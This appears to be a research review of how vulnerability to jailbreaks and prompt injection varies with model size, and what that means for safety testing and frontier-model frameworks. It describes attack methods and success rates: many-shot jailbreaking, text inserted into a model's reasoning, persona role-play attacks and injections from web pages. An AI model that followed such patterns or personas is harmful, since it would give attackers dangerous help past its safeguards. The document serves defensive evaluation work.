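A third account treats in-context learning as the updating of beliefs by Bayes' rule. The model begins with some odds that it is continuing a text in which the assistant complies, and each example raises them. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a law from this idea. For two possible behaviours, it implies:

odds after *n* examples = starting odds × *b*^*n*

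where *b* is the strength of the evidence in one example. Suppose the starting odds are one to a million and *b* is 1.2. The odds become even after about 76 examples. If safety training cuts the starting odds to one to a billion, that number rises only to about 114. If *b* is 1.3 and the starting odds are still one to a million, it falls to about 53.

A simple explanation of the training results is that safety training lowers the starting odds but does not change *b*. Arora and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model before and after Meta's instruction tuning. The tuned model started with lower odds of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back.

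The account alone doesn't predict the effect of size, because size could change the starting odds, the strength of each example or both. Arora and colleagues tested this in toy models with about 8 to 114 million parameters. They trained the models on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on one source to suppress the other four. Fine-tuning shifted the starting odds more slowly in the larger models. If this also holds for real models, giving every size the same amount of safety training will leave the larger ones easier to return to their old behaviour.

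That conflicts with Howe and colleagues' results, in which larger classifiers needed fewer adversarial training examples to reach a given level of resistance. Arora and colleagues gave all the toy models the same training compute, so the larger ones made fewer passes over the data, which, rather than size, might explain the toy result.

Arora and colleagues tested the Bayesian law on seven real language models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. It fitted about as well as three other laws, including the power law. These results don't show whether the Bayesian law is the right one, so the researchers do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

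The simplest Bayesian version also gives every example equal weight, which is hard to reconcile with a power law. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) resolves this by giving later examples less weight, so that the logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to *n*^(1−α) instead of *n*. The resulting curve is still S-shaped, so a model may hardly react to a long series of examples and then change its behaviour quite suddenly. A test that used slightly too few examples to reach that change would make the model look safe.

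The effect of model size can depend on the kind of text in the prompt. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how strongly text in the prompt sways a model's next-word prediction, using seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Random text swayed the larger models more, but text that contradicted the facts swayed them less. The second trend seems to conflict with the reversed-label results, in which larger models gave up correct answers more easily. One difference is that the reversed labels formed a consistent pattern over many examples, which a model can learn as a rule. Many-shot jailbreaking prompts also contain such a pattern.

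### Training that flattened the curve

The first defences Anil and colleagues tried without retraining the model gave mixed results. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt reduced the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%, but placing a written warning before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. They did not measure how much the warning interfered with ordinary use.

Later work found that training can also change the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply, ordinary conversations, and a few harmless pattern-learning tasks. On three of four test sets, adding examples to the prompt no longer made the unwanted reply more likely. On the longest prompts, two language models acting as judges rated 54% to 79% of replies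 to harmful requests as appropriate before fine-tuning and 96% to 99% afterward.

The model could still learn from harmless examples on the one task that tested this, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. This suggests that a developer can teach a model to disregard one kind of example without damaging in-context learning in general. The main drawback was that the judges more often preferred the original model's replies in long, harmless conversations.

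Ackerman and Panickssery think their training succeeded where Anil and colleagues' had failed because it covered attacks in a wider range of formats. Attack length may also have mattered. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 65 examples and tested with no more than 48. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to 30, so some of their test attacks were longer than any in training. On the fourth test set the slope was flatter but had not disappeared, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples. That would take about 32,000 tokens, four times what they could test, but some models already accepted millions of tokens in 2024.

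They also tested *input sanitisation*, in which the company running a model removes the special markers that separate one speaker from another from the user's text. On its own, this stopped almost all harmful answers but fewer than half of the insults that another set of examples encouraged. They suspect it worked this well partly because an 8-billion-parameter model is poor at interpreting unfamiliar markers. If larger models comprehend prompts better, they would read such markers more easily and gain less protection. They tested only one size, so this remains a guess, as does any claim that the fine-tuning would work equally well on a larger model.

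### Text inserted into a model's own reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they tend to continue from whatever is already written there. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when someone else has written part of that reasoning. They tested several sizes each of DeepSeek's R1-Distill, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep models.

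When Yang and colleagues asked R1-Distill models whether a passage of reasoning was relevant to a question, the larger models judged better. But when they inserted a short passage about a different question at the start of a model's reasoning, the larger models recovered less well. The smallest model scored about 1.3 times as high on this test as the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures and found that in 28 it had continued in the manner of the inserted text.

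They then ran a jailbreak test with 200 harmful requests. The user's question was harmless, and the inserted text introduced the harmful request. In all three groups, the smallest model gave the fewest harmful answers. It was also the most likely to return to the user's question and answer it, so it did not resist the attack just because it was unable to give useful answers.

In the R1-Distill models, the trend reversed when nearly the same text appeared in the user's message, and the larger models resisted better. A general difference in how readily each size refuses cannot explain both results, since the models were the same. It may be that whatever these models had learned about refusing applied mainly to what users write, and that the larger ones were also more inclined to continue their own reasoning consistently. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

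The comparison of sizes is weaker for R1-Distill, which is not a family in the narrow sense. DeepSeek built some of the models on Qwen2.5 and others on Llama, and based the smallest one tested on a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics. Still, agreement among three groups is more convincing than a result from any one of them. The result supports a broader form of the hypothesis, in which larger models more closely follow whatever pattern is already in their context. However, an inserted passage is not a set of examples, and no one has shown that the two effects share a cause.

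An attacker also needs a way to write into the model's reasoning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, but Yang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because their developers did not allow it. The researchers point out that a model that searches the web while it reasons could still take in hostile text from its search results.

### Evidence from newer models

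A search found no study comparing many-shot jailbreaking across model sizes for models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used models from 2024 and reports that larger Llama models were more vulnerable in some of its tests. Those tests counted successful attacks instead of measuring the probability of a fixed reply, so the larger models' fluency is less likely to skew the comparison. But Kim and colleagues doubt that in-context learning fully explains how the attacks work, because adding examples sometimes made an attack less successful. If very long prompts weaken refusals for some other reason, larger models could be more vulnerable without learning faster from examples.

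Recent results on other attacks are a poor substitute for tests of many-shot attacks. The peaks at middle sizes in *JailBound* come from optimised prompts, which do not depend on a long series of examples. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, public templates raised the odds of success by a similar factor for large and small models. The study concludes that testing with plain requests understates the risk for every model but ranks the models roughly correctly. If the exponent grows with model size, that conclusion would not hold for many-shot attacks, because the order could change with the length of the prompt, as it does at 1,024 examples in the invented case above.

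## Does skill at playing characters help attackers?

Pretraining text includes the words of real and fictional people, and a model that predicts text well can imitate many of them. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful assistant who refuses harmful requests. Many jailbreaks assign the model a different character who would comply. If larger models play assigned characters more faithfully, they may also be more likely to abandon the assistant's refusals.

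Let *s* be the chance that a model stays in the assigned character, *h* the chance that it gives a harmful answer while in character, and *r* the chance that it gives one as the ordinary assistant:

ASR = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

As an invented example, suppose *h* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.05. A small model that stays in character half the time has an ASR of 32.5%, and a large one that does so 90% of the time has an ASR of 54.5%. But if the large model stays in character just as often while withholding the dangerous details, so that *h* is only 0.2, its ASR is 18.5%. The persona hypothesis therefore holds only if *s* rises with size and *h* does not fall much.

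Larger models might instead be easier to jailbreak because they follow instructions better, since "play this character" is itself an instruction. The two explanations lead to different predictions when a character's values conflict with a direct order. Suppose a prompt tells the model to play a scrupulous doctor and also to answer every question. If instruction following is the cause, larger models should give more harmful answers than smaller ones. If skill at playing characters is the cause, they should give fewer, because the doctor would refuse harmful requests. None of the studies below ran this test.

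### How much better larger models play characters

Larger models seem to be only modestly better at playing characters. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) found that role-playing improves only a little with model size, and that reasoning training disrupts the trend. In *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 2.94 on a character-playing benchmark with a plain prompt, and the 3-billion-parameter one averaged 2.68. Most of the gain was in how the character behaved and spoke, and the larger model scored lower on bringing the character's knowledge into the conversation. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) tested 41 personas on multiple-choice questions and found that larger models gave more stable answers when settings such as the prompt format changed.

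### Moral judgements in character

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured how much a persona changes a model's values. They gave 15 models 100 personas each and asked every persona each of the 30 questions in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times. The questionnaire is a psychological test that covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with answers rated from 0 to 5.

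*Moral robustness* is consistency within one persona. If σ̄ is the standard deviation of the repeated answers, averaged over all personas and questions, then:

robustness = 1 / σ̄

*Moral susceptibility* is how much the answers differ between personas. For each question *q*, τ_q is the standard deviation of the 100 personas' average ratings, and:

susceptibility = the average of τ_q over the 30 questions

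Robustness here means consistency across repeated answers, not resistance to a persona, so a model that gives a gangster's opinions ten times out of ten scores as highly robust. Susceptibility is more relevant to the persona hypothesis.

| Series, from smaller to larger | Susceptibility | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet) | 0.747, 0.751 | 92.0, 107.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Flash Lite, Flash) | 0.809, 1.043 | 27.7, 10.0 |
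| GPT-4o (Mini, full) | 0.663, 0.793 | 12.9, 9.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (Nano, Mini, full) | 0.723, 0.827, 0.821 | 12.3, 11.3, 14.5 |
| Grok 4 (Fast, full) | 0.915, 0.773 | 3.3, 3.3 |
| Llama 4 (Scout, Maverick) | 0.667, 0.706 | 4.6, 4.4 |
| DeepSeek (V3, V3.1) | 0.698, 0.794 | 3.3, 4.1 |

Susceptibility rose by 0.056 ± 0.035 for each step up in size, with a separate baseline for each series. If size made no difference, a trend this strong would appear about 15% of the time (*p* = 0.150). Several developers do not publish parameter counts, so Costa and colleagues used each model's rank within its series, which treats every step as equal. The DeepSeek models are successive versions rather than different sizes. Leaving them out hardly changes the slope (0.051 by the figures in the table), but leaving out the Gemini pair lowers it to 0.036.

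Size had no systematic effect on robustness. Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness, and the Claude models were far more robust than the rest. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines robustness and pretraining determines susceptibility. The first inference is plausible, though they did not compare any model before and after post-training. The second is less certain because family accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility. That could be chance (*p* = 0.137), but 15 models are too few to rule out a real effect.

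This is weak support for the persona hypothesis. The slope is only about 7% of the average susceptibility, and it may not be real. Changing a model's moral judgements is also different from jailbreaking it, since a model can rate loyalty more highly when it plays a soldier and still refuse to explain how to build a weapon.

### Refusals in character

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. It compared two sizes each of Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Llama-Nemotron (8 and 49 billion), and also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers asked harmful questions and harmless ones that sound harmful.

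At the start of a conversation, models in character answered more of the harmful questions than the same models without a persona, and refused more of the harmless ones. As the conversations went on, the models slipped out of character and refused harmful questions more often. So within a single model, staying in character went with fewer refusals of harmful questions, as the hypothesis predicts.

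In larger models, however, the persona changed scores on these questions less, even though the models kept more of the character over a long conversation. In the formula, *s* rose with size, but *h* apparently moved closer to *r*. In the 2023 tests of OpenAI's models, the strongest role-play attack also worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The comparison covers only three pairs of models, and the researchers chose the characters because they were well known, not because they would be willing to help with crimes. Their judge also counted any reply without an explicit refusal as an answer, even a joke. When they asked the smaller Gemma model, playing the comic office manager Michael Scott, how to "snipe" a politician, its reply treated the word as meaning public criticism. Some of the smaller models' apparent compliance may have been equally harmless.

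Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that models followed ordinary instructions less well when playing a character than when not, although this gap too was smaller in larger models. This makes it less likely that playing a character is just a form of instruction following.

Liu and Lin (2025), however, found in *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* that psychological pressure worked as well or slightly better on larger models in three families. On GLM, it worked 92.5% of the time at 9 billion parameters and 94.0% at 32 billion. They attributed this to larger models absorbing an assigned persona more fully, but did not test that explanation.

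### One persona, opposite effects

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* that the same persona does not push most models in the same direction. We would expect it to if a persona weakened refusals because of the character's values. They prepared jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests against seven open-weight models with no persona, then resent them after giving the model one of five personality descriptions. None of the descriptions mentioned safety, and the harmful requests never succeeded without a jailbreak.

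For 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona made the attack more successful. Under one attack, an extraverted persona raised the attack success rate from 2% to 16% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but lowered it from 90% to 38% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. A conscientious persona raised the rate on the Llama 2 model from 2% to 58%, although one might expect such a persona to be cautious.

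The wording of the persona description also affected the ASR. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the ASR was 14% with no persona and 6% with an agreeable one, but it averaged 18.4% across ten paraphrases of the agreeable description. A tester who used only the original wording would have concluded that agreeableness protects the model.

The two Llama 2 models, both from 2023, are the study's only pair of sizes from one family, and their results conflict. Park and colleagues gave both models 15 everyday roles that users had shared online, such as data analyst and English tutor. The average attack success rate was about 52% on the smaller model, up from 2% with no role, and about 25% on the larger, up from 14%. The smaller model had the higher rate in 13 of the 15 roles. But on two other sets of harmful requests, personality descriptions left the smaller model at 0%, while the larger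 one ranged from 7% to 50% on one set and from 2% to 14% on the other. Those tests used a judge that looked for refusal phrases and agreed with human reviewers only 62% of the time, compared with 92% for the GPT-4 judge in the main tests.

The simple form of the persona hypothesis doesn't easily explain the results for everyday roles. Playing a data analyst raised the smaller model's ASR to 74%, even though a data analyst wouldn't obviously help with a crime. Perhaps playing any character other than the usual assistant weakens refusals.

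### Whether larger models hold the assistant character more firmly

The assistant is also a character, so if larger models are better at staying in character, they may be better at staying in this one, which would make it harder for an attacker to replace. A larger model might also treat a role as a performance by the assistant, and speak like a villain without giving harmful help.

The evidence from ordinary conversation is against this. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of models discuss 36 personal themes without assigning any persona. Small models often said they were an AI. Larger ones tended to invent human memories and feelings, then treat them as facts about themselves. The researchers also took 40 psychological measures at three points in each conversation. In Llama 3.1, 23 of these showed no statistically significant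 change at 8 billion parameters, compared with 6 at 70 billion and 7 at 405 billion. The number also fell with size in Mixtral and Qwen2, though less steeply.

So larger models left the assistant character more readily even when nobody was attacking them. But Choi and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and a model that invents a childhood may still refuse harmful requests. In *Persistent Personas?*, larger models stayed in character better, but the prompt had assigned them that character, so the two results do not contradict each other.

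Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, has begun to measure how firmly models hold the assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and recorded their average internal activity for each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the activity of the default assistant. The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis, with roles such as consultant and reviewer towards one end and ghost and bard towards the other.

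Persona jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time on these models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Lu and colleagues reduced this by *activation capping*, which stops a model from moving too far from the assistant. If *x* is the model's internal activity at one layer, *v* the axis (with length 1) and τ the lowest position allowed, then:

new *x* = *x* − *v* × min(*x* · *v* − τ, 0)

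If the model's position on the axis, *x* · *v*, is 3 and the minimum is 5, the formula moves it 2 units towards the assistant. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. Capping several layers at once cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on the two models tested, without lowering overall scores on tests that included instruction following. In one conversation, a capped model still accepted the role of a criminal information broker but refused harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. A model can therefore stay in character (a high *s*) while rarely giving harmful answers (a low *h*).

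The new character's values also mattered. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but a model that had just played a demon gave more harmful answers than one that had just played an angel. The prompts asked for both roles in much the same way, so instruction following alone does not easily explain the difference.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant character. They studied one model from each of three families, with 27, 32 and 70 billion parameters, so their results do not show whether the tie gets stronger with size. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that 23 models from ten organisations drifted from the assistant character in long coding sessions, and that neither a model's family nor its reasoning tier alone predicted how far it drifted. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) defends against jailbreaks by training a safe character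 into a model's weights. A search found no interpretability work from 2025 or 2026 that compares how stable the assistant character is across model sizes within one family.

### An experiment to decide between them

A decisive test could add personas to the earlier design, which isolates size by giving every model the same training. Each model would play matched pairs of characters, such as a scrupulous chemist and an unscrupulous one, and also answer with no persona. Prompts would describe the characters without sample replies, since larger models may also learn more from examples. Each description would need several paraphrases, because the choice of wording can reverse the result.

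Harmless questions would show how well each model stays in character, which estimates *s*. Harmful ones would show how often it gives usable harmful help while in character, which estimates *h*. In half the trials, the prompt would also order the model to answer every question. The explanations predict different changes in ASR as size increases:

| Explanation | Unscrupulous character, no order | Scrupulous character, ordered to answer |
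|---|---|---|
| Larger models play assigned characters better | Rises | Falls |
| Larger models hold the assistant character more firmly | Falls | Falls |
| Larger models follow instructions better | Rises | Rises |

Researchers could then find the Assistant Axis separately in each model size and repeat the trials with capping. If a larger model is easier to jailbreak because it leaves the assistant character more easily, capping should lower its ASR to about the smaller model's.

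## What safety testing can assume about models of different sizes

Researchers have not settled why some larger models are easier to jailbreak than smaller ones in the same family. Developers, their customers and regulators still rely on assumptions about size when they choose which models to test and how thoroughly. Four of these assumptions are common, and each fails under different conditions.

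### A larger model is at least as resistant as its smaller sibling

A company that upgrades a product to the larger model in a family and keeps its test results from the smaller one is assuming that the larger model is at least as hard to attack. This is often true. In Gray Swan's competition, for example, the largest Claude model was the hardest to hijack. But injections succeeded about three times as often against GPT-5 as against GPT-5-Nano, and the larger Llama 3.1 model did worse than the smaller one against five of the six attacks that Meng and colleagues tried.

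The assumption is most likely to fail when an attack requires an ability that the smaller model lacks, or when the developer used different refusal training for the two sizes. Customers can rarely tell whether either is true, and a narrow test can mislead them. For example, a company that tested StableLM-2 only with plain requests would have found the larger model much more resistant and missed two other attacks that worked better on it than on the smaller one. It is safer to test the larger model separately, with every type of attack the product is likely to face.

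### A smaller model can stand in for a larger one in attack tests

Testing on a small model saves a lot of computation, and many academic researchers cannot run the largest models at all. A developer may also want to test a defence on a small model before paying to train a large one.

Testing a smaller model in place of a larger one can miss attacks that depend on abilities only the larger model has, such as the two that never worked on the smallest Gemma 3 model. It can also flag attacks that fail on the larger model, since an attack may exploit a quirk of one model. Chang and colleagues found that even models of the same size trained on the same data had such quirks.

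A small model is still useful for choosing which attacks to try on a large one. In an invented example, a tester has 1,000 candidate attacks, 50 of which would work on the large model. The small model breaks on 200, including 20 of those 50. Trying only these 200 on the large model cuts the number of attempts by four-fifths and doubles the share that succeed, from 5% to 10%. The tester finds 20 attacks that work but misses the other 30, and learns very little about how many were missed.

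If testers use a small model as a stand-in for a larger one, they can miss attacks that work only on the larger model. How many they miss will depend on the type of attack. They can estimate the number by running a random sample of the attacks on both models, including some that failed on the small one. The estimate would apply only to attacks like those in the sample.

### A less capable sibling needs less testing

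This assumption appears in official European Union guidance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter does not cover a smaller model in the same family if that model poses no systemic risk.

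For models that do fall under the chapter, a developer can reduce its obligations by showing that one model is "similarly safe or safer" than another, called the *safe reference model*. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
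- The developer has no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the other model with the reference, separately for each risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk, apart from differences too small to matter.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to make the risk materially greater.

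*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the idea with the Claude models. In its example, a developer trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

The exemptions mostly concern outside scrutiny. The developer of a similarly safe model does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. It does not have to publish a summary of its report to the AI Office, and it can also skip the six-monthly update of that report if the model qualifies for every risk identified. It still has to assess the model itself and justify the comparison. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do everything it skipped.

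Comparing a model's benchmark scores with those of a reference model works well when the reference model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. A model in the same family that scores no higher lacks them too, so it hardly matters how easy it is to jailbreak. The comparison works less well when the reference model has dangerous abilities and is acceptable only because its safeguards work. Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs a score of 60 on some test to give serious help with a weapon, and that the large model scores 80 and the small one 65. The small model scores no higher than the large one, but both can give that help. If the small model refuses less reliably, attackers will prefer it.

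The condition about safeguards should cover this case, but it applies only to *known* differences, and a developer that has never attacked the smaller model may not know of any. The European Commission's Code partly makes up for this by requiring a wide safety margin where information is missing. It also requires developers to test their safeguards under jailbreaking, more thoroughly the more their case for release depends on them. A developer should also count differences in training as known differences. If it trained the large model to refuse through reinforcement learning and made the small one by distillation, it has reason to expect that one will resist jailbreaks better than the other.

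### Smaller siblings in company frameworks

Under its own framework for severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google tests a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first outside release. It tests a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier case for release. Google judges this from the version's origin, size, input and output types, and benchmark scores. It "may" apply the same check to non-frontier models, which probably include many small siblings. If a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable.

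A later version that was equally capable but easier to jailbreak would not trigger a new capability test under these rules. The EU's Code is broader, since a developer must review its whole framework if its safeguards have become materially less effective.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly released model, whatever its size, and discusses how well its safeguards work. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and has to justify each grouping. Between reports, a newly released model needs its own risk analysis only if it is significantly more capable than those already analysed. A new small model could therefore be in use for months before a risk report covers it, although Anthropic also publishes system cards for new models.

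The same policy relies partly on classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and models' answers. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep these classifiers at least as robust as its first version. If one classifier screened every model in a family, attackers would gain less from choosing the model that refuses least. But attacks that only the larger model can decode might still get past the classifier.

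OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also ties safeguards to capability. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for biological or chemical weapons must have strong protection against misuse before release, but the rule does not require this for a sibling below the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California and EU legal requirements, includes two precautions that matter for a small model just under a threshold. OpenAI treats a single capability test as a lower bound, since better tools may later get more out of the model, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. These rules may change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching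 the highest thresholds.

Basing safety tests on a model's capability makes sense for catastrophic harm, because a model that cannot design a weapon will not design one even when jailbroken. But this approach works poorly for harms that need little ability, such as leaking a customer's records.

### A trend over the sizes measured continues beyond them

Anyone planning safeguards for a future model has to extrapolate. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will become less effective, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage. Both claims depend on a trend continuing. The European Commission's Code calls for developers to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk and to consider how likely their safeguards are to become more or less effective.

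The best-known warning against extrapolating across model sizes comes from research on general performance. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters, on the eleven winning tasks of the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse. Training the largest PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, four to five times as many as any model in the original contest. On six tasks, performance fell as the models got larger and then recovered at the largest sizes. It improved steadily on one task and kept getting worse on the other four.

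The prompt injection task was one of those four. When the prompt included one worked example, performance on this task also fell and then recovered, but the largest model still did little or no better than the smallest. Recovery was often partial on the other tasks too, so a U-shaped curve does not mean that the largest model performs well.

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Middle-sized models can do only the distractor, so they score worse than the small ones, while the largest models learn to ignore it. This resembles the idea that a middle-sized model can understand an attack before it can recognise the harmful intent. Wei, Kim and colleagues did not test their explanation, and McKenzie and colleagues put only four of the eleven tasks in the distractor group.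 McKenzie and colleagues attributed the injection task to larger models relying more on what they learned in pretraining and less on what the prompt tells them. If the causes differ, a recovery on one task is little reason to expect a recovery on another.

*JailBound*'s results show that a forecast of a larger model's attack success rate based on smaller models in the same family can be wrong by more than 40 percentage points in either direction. In Gemma 3, a straight line fitted to the rates at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters against the logarithm of size predicts about 78% at 27 billion, but the actual rate was 37.4%. In Qwen2.5, the same kind of line through the rates at 0.5 and 1.5 billion predicts about 8% at 3 billion, but the actual rate was 51.2%.

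Each forecast uses only two or three model sizes from a single study. A longer series would give better forecasts, but it would not show where the trend reverses if every size in it is below that point. A developer can use a trend to decide what to prepare for, as long as it then tests the new model before release.

### Resistance and expected harm

A model that resists attacks better can still be the more dangerous one, because harm also depends on what the model can do for an attacker who succeeds:

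expected harm = chance of a successful attack × harm if it succeeds

The EU's Code calls for developers to estimate the same two parts, the probability and severity of harm. In the hypothetical example below, the large model is eight times as hard to jailbreak but can help with something fifty times as harmful. The last two columns are for an attacker who makes up to 50 independent attempts and stops at the first success.

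| Model | ASR, one attempt | Harm if it succeeds | Expected harm, one attempt | Chance of success within 50 attempts | Expected harm, up to 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | Almost 100% | 1 |
| Large | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 92% | 46 |

With one attempt, the large model's expected harm is about six times the small model's. With 50 attempts, it is 46 times as high, because repeated attempts reduce the large model's advantage in resistance but not the difference in ability between the two models. The large model would need an attack success rate of 0.8% to match the small model's expected harm on a single attempt.

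More capable models therefore need to resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that its new model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so OpenAI decided that it needed stronger safeguards. An attack success rate that was tolerable for an earlier model may be far too high for Astra, even if Astra is no easier to jailbreak.

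The larger model can also be the safer one under this formula. If an attacker only wants an agent to forward a private email, a small model can do this as well as a large one, so the harm is equal and the model that is easier to jailbreak is more dangerous. The chance of success and the harm have to refer to the same event. A benchmark that counts any non-refusal as a success will exaggerate the danger of a small model that complies but gives useless instructions.

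### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A developer can limit the harm from a successful jailbreak by sending some requests to a less capable model, even if that model is easier to jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that do this.

Suppose the two models in the table work together this way, and a filter catches 90% of attacks and sends them to the small model. The other 10% reach the large one. On a single attempt:

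ASR = 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.5%

expected harm = 0.1 × 5% × 50 + 0.9 × 40% × 1 = 0.61

Without the filter, the ASR is 5% and the expected harm is 2.5. The filter makes attacks seven times as likely to succeed but reduces the expected harm by about three-quarters. A tester who reported only the ASR would conclude that the filter had made things much worse.

The calculation assumes that the attacks the filter misses are no more likely than others to fool the large model. They may well be more likely to, since a disguise that hides a request's purpose from the filter could also hide it from the model. In the worst case, the filter misses every attack that would have worked on the large model. The large model then contributes the same expected harm as before (2.5) and the small one adds 0.36, so the total of 2.86 is higher than with no filter. Testing the filter and the two models separately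 would not reveal this, so the tester has to attack the whole system.

An arrangement like this also weakens the case for doing less testing on the weaker model in a family. If the filter works, harmful requests make up a much larger share of what that model receives than they would if its requests came from ordinary users.

### Small models that read untrusted text

Small models are cheap and fast, which makes them attractive for bulk work such as sorting email or reading web pages. A small model doing this work receives many more prompt injections than a larger model in the same family that handles only the difficult cases.

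Suppose a small model processes a million web pages a day, a large one processes 10,000, and one page in 10,000 contains an injection. The small model then encounters 100 injections a day and the large one encounters one. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections from real web pages worked about 4% of the time on small models and 1% on large ones. At those rates, an injection would hijack the small model about four times a day and the large one about once every 100 days, mostly because the small model processes 100 times as many pages.

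The harm from each hijacking depends mainly on what the agent has permission to do. The European Commission's Code lists access to tools and the number of users as possible sources of systemic risk, but the quick benchmarks used to compare models in the same family are unlikely to measure either. An operator can reduce the harm by letting the small model read text without giving it any tools. Its summaries may still carry an injected instruction to a larger model that has tools, so the operator should treat them as untrusted text too. Replacing the small model with a larger one would cost more and might not help, as the results for GPT-5 show.

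### The cost of testing every size

A developer that assumed nothing about size would test every model against every type of attack. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate (ASR) is about 3/*n*, so showing that an ASR is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success. With four model sizes and four types of attack, there are 16 combinations to test, which takes about 4,800 attempts. Showing that every ASR is below 0.1% takes about 48,000.

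Making that many attempts is fairly cheap with programs but not with skilled people. The 464 participants in Gray Swan's competition made about 21,000 attempts per model, using only prompt injections. Preparation and analysis also take time. The EU's Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, so 16 evaluations done one after another would take 320 working days, longer than many models remain the newest in their family. Teams can shorten this by working in parallel and reusing much of the same software, but they still need staff.

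Testers can save effort by running fixed, automated attacks on every size and keeping human attackers for the models with the highest expected harm, including small ones that will read a lot of untrusted text. Human attackers should also examine any size that does noticeably worse than the sizes just above and below it. Testing only the smallest and largest models also saves effort but is riskier. In *JailBound*'s tests of Gemma 3, it would have missed the peak at 12 billion parameters.
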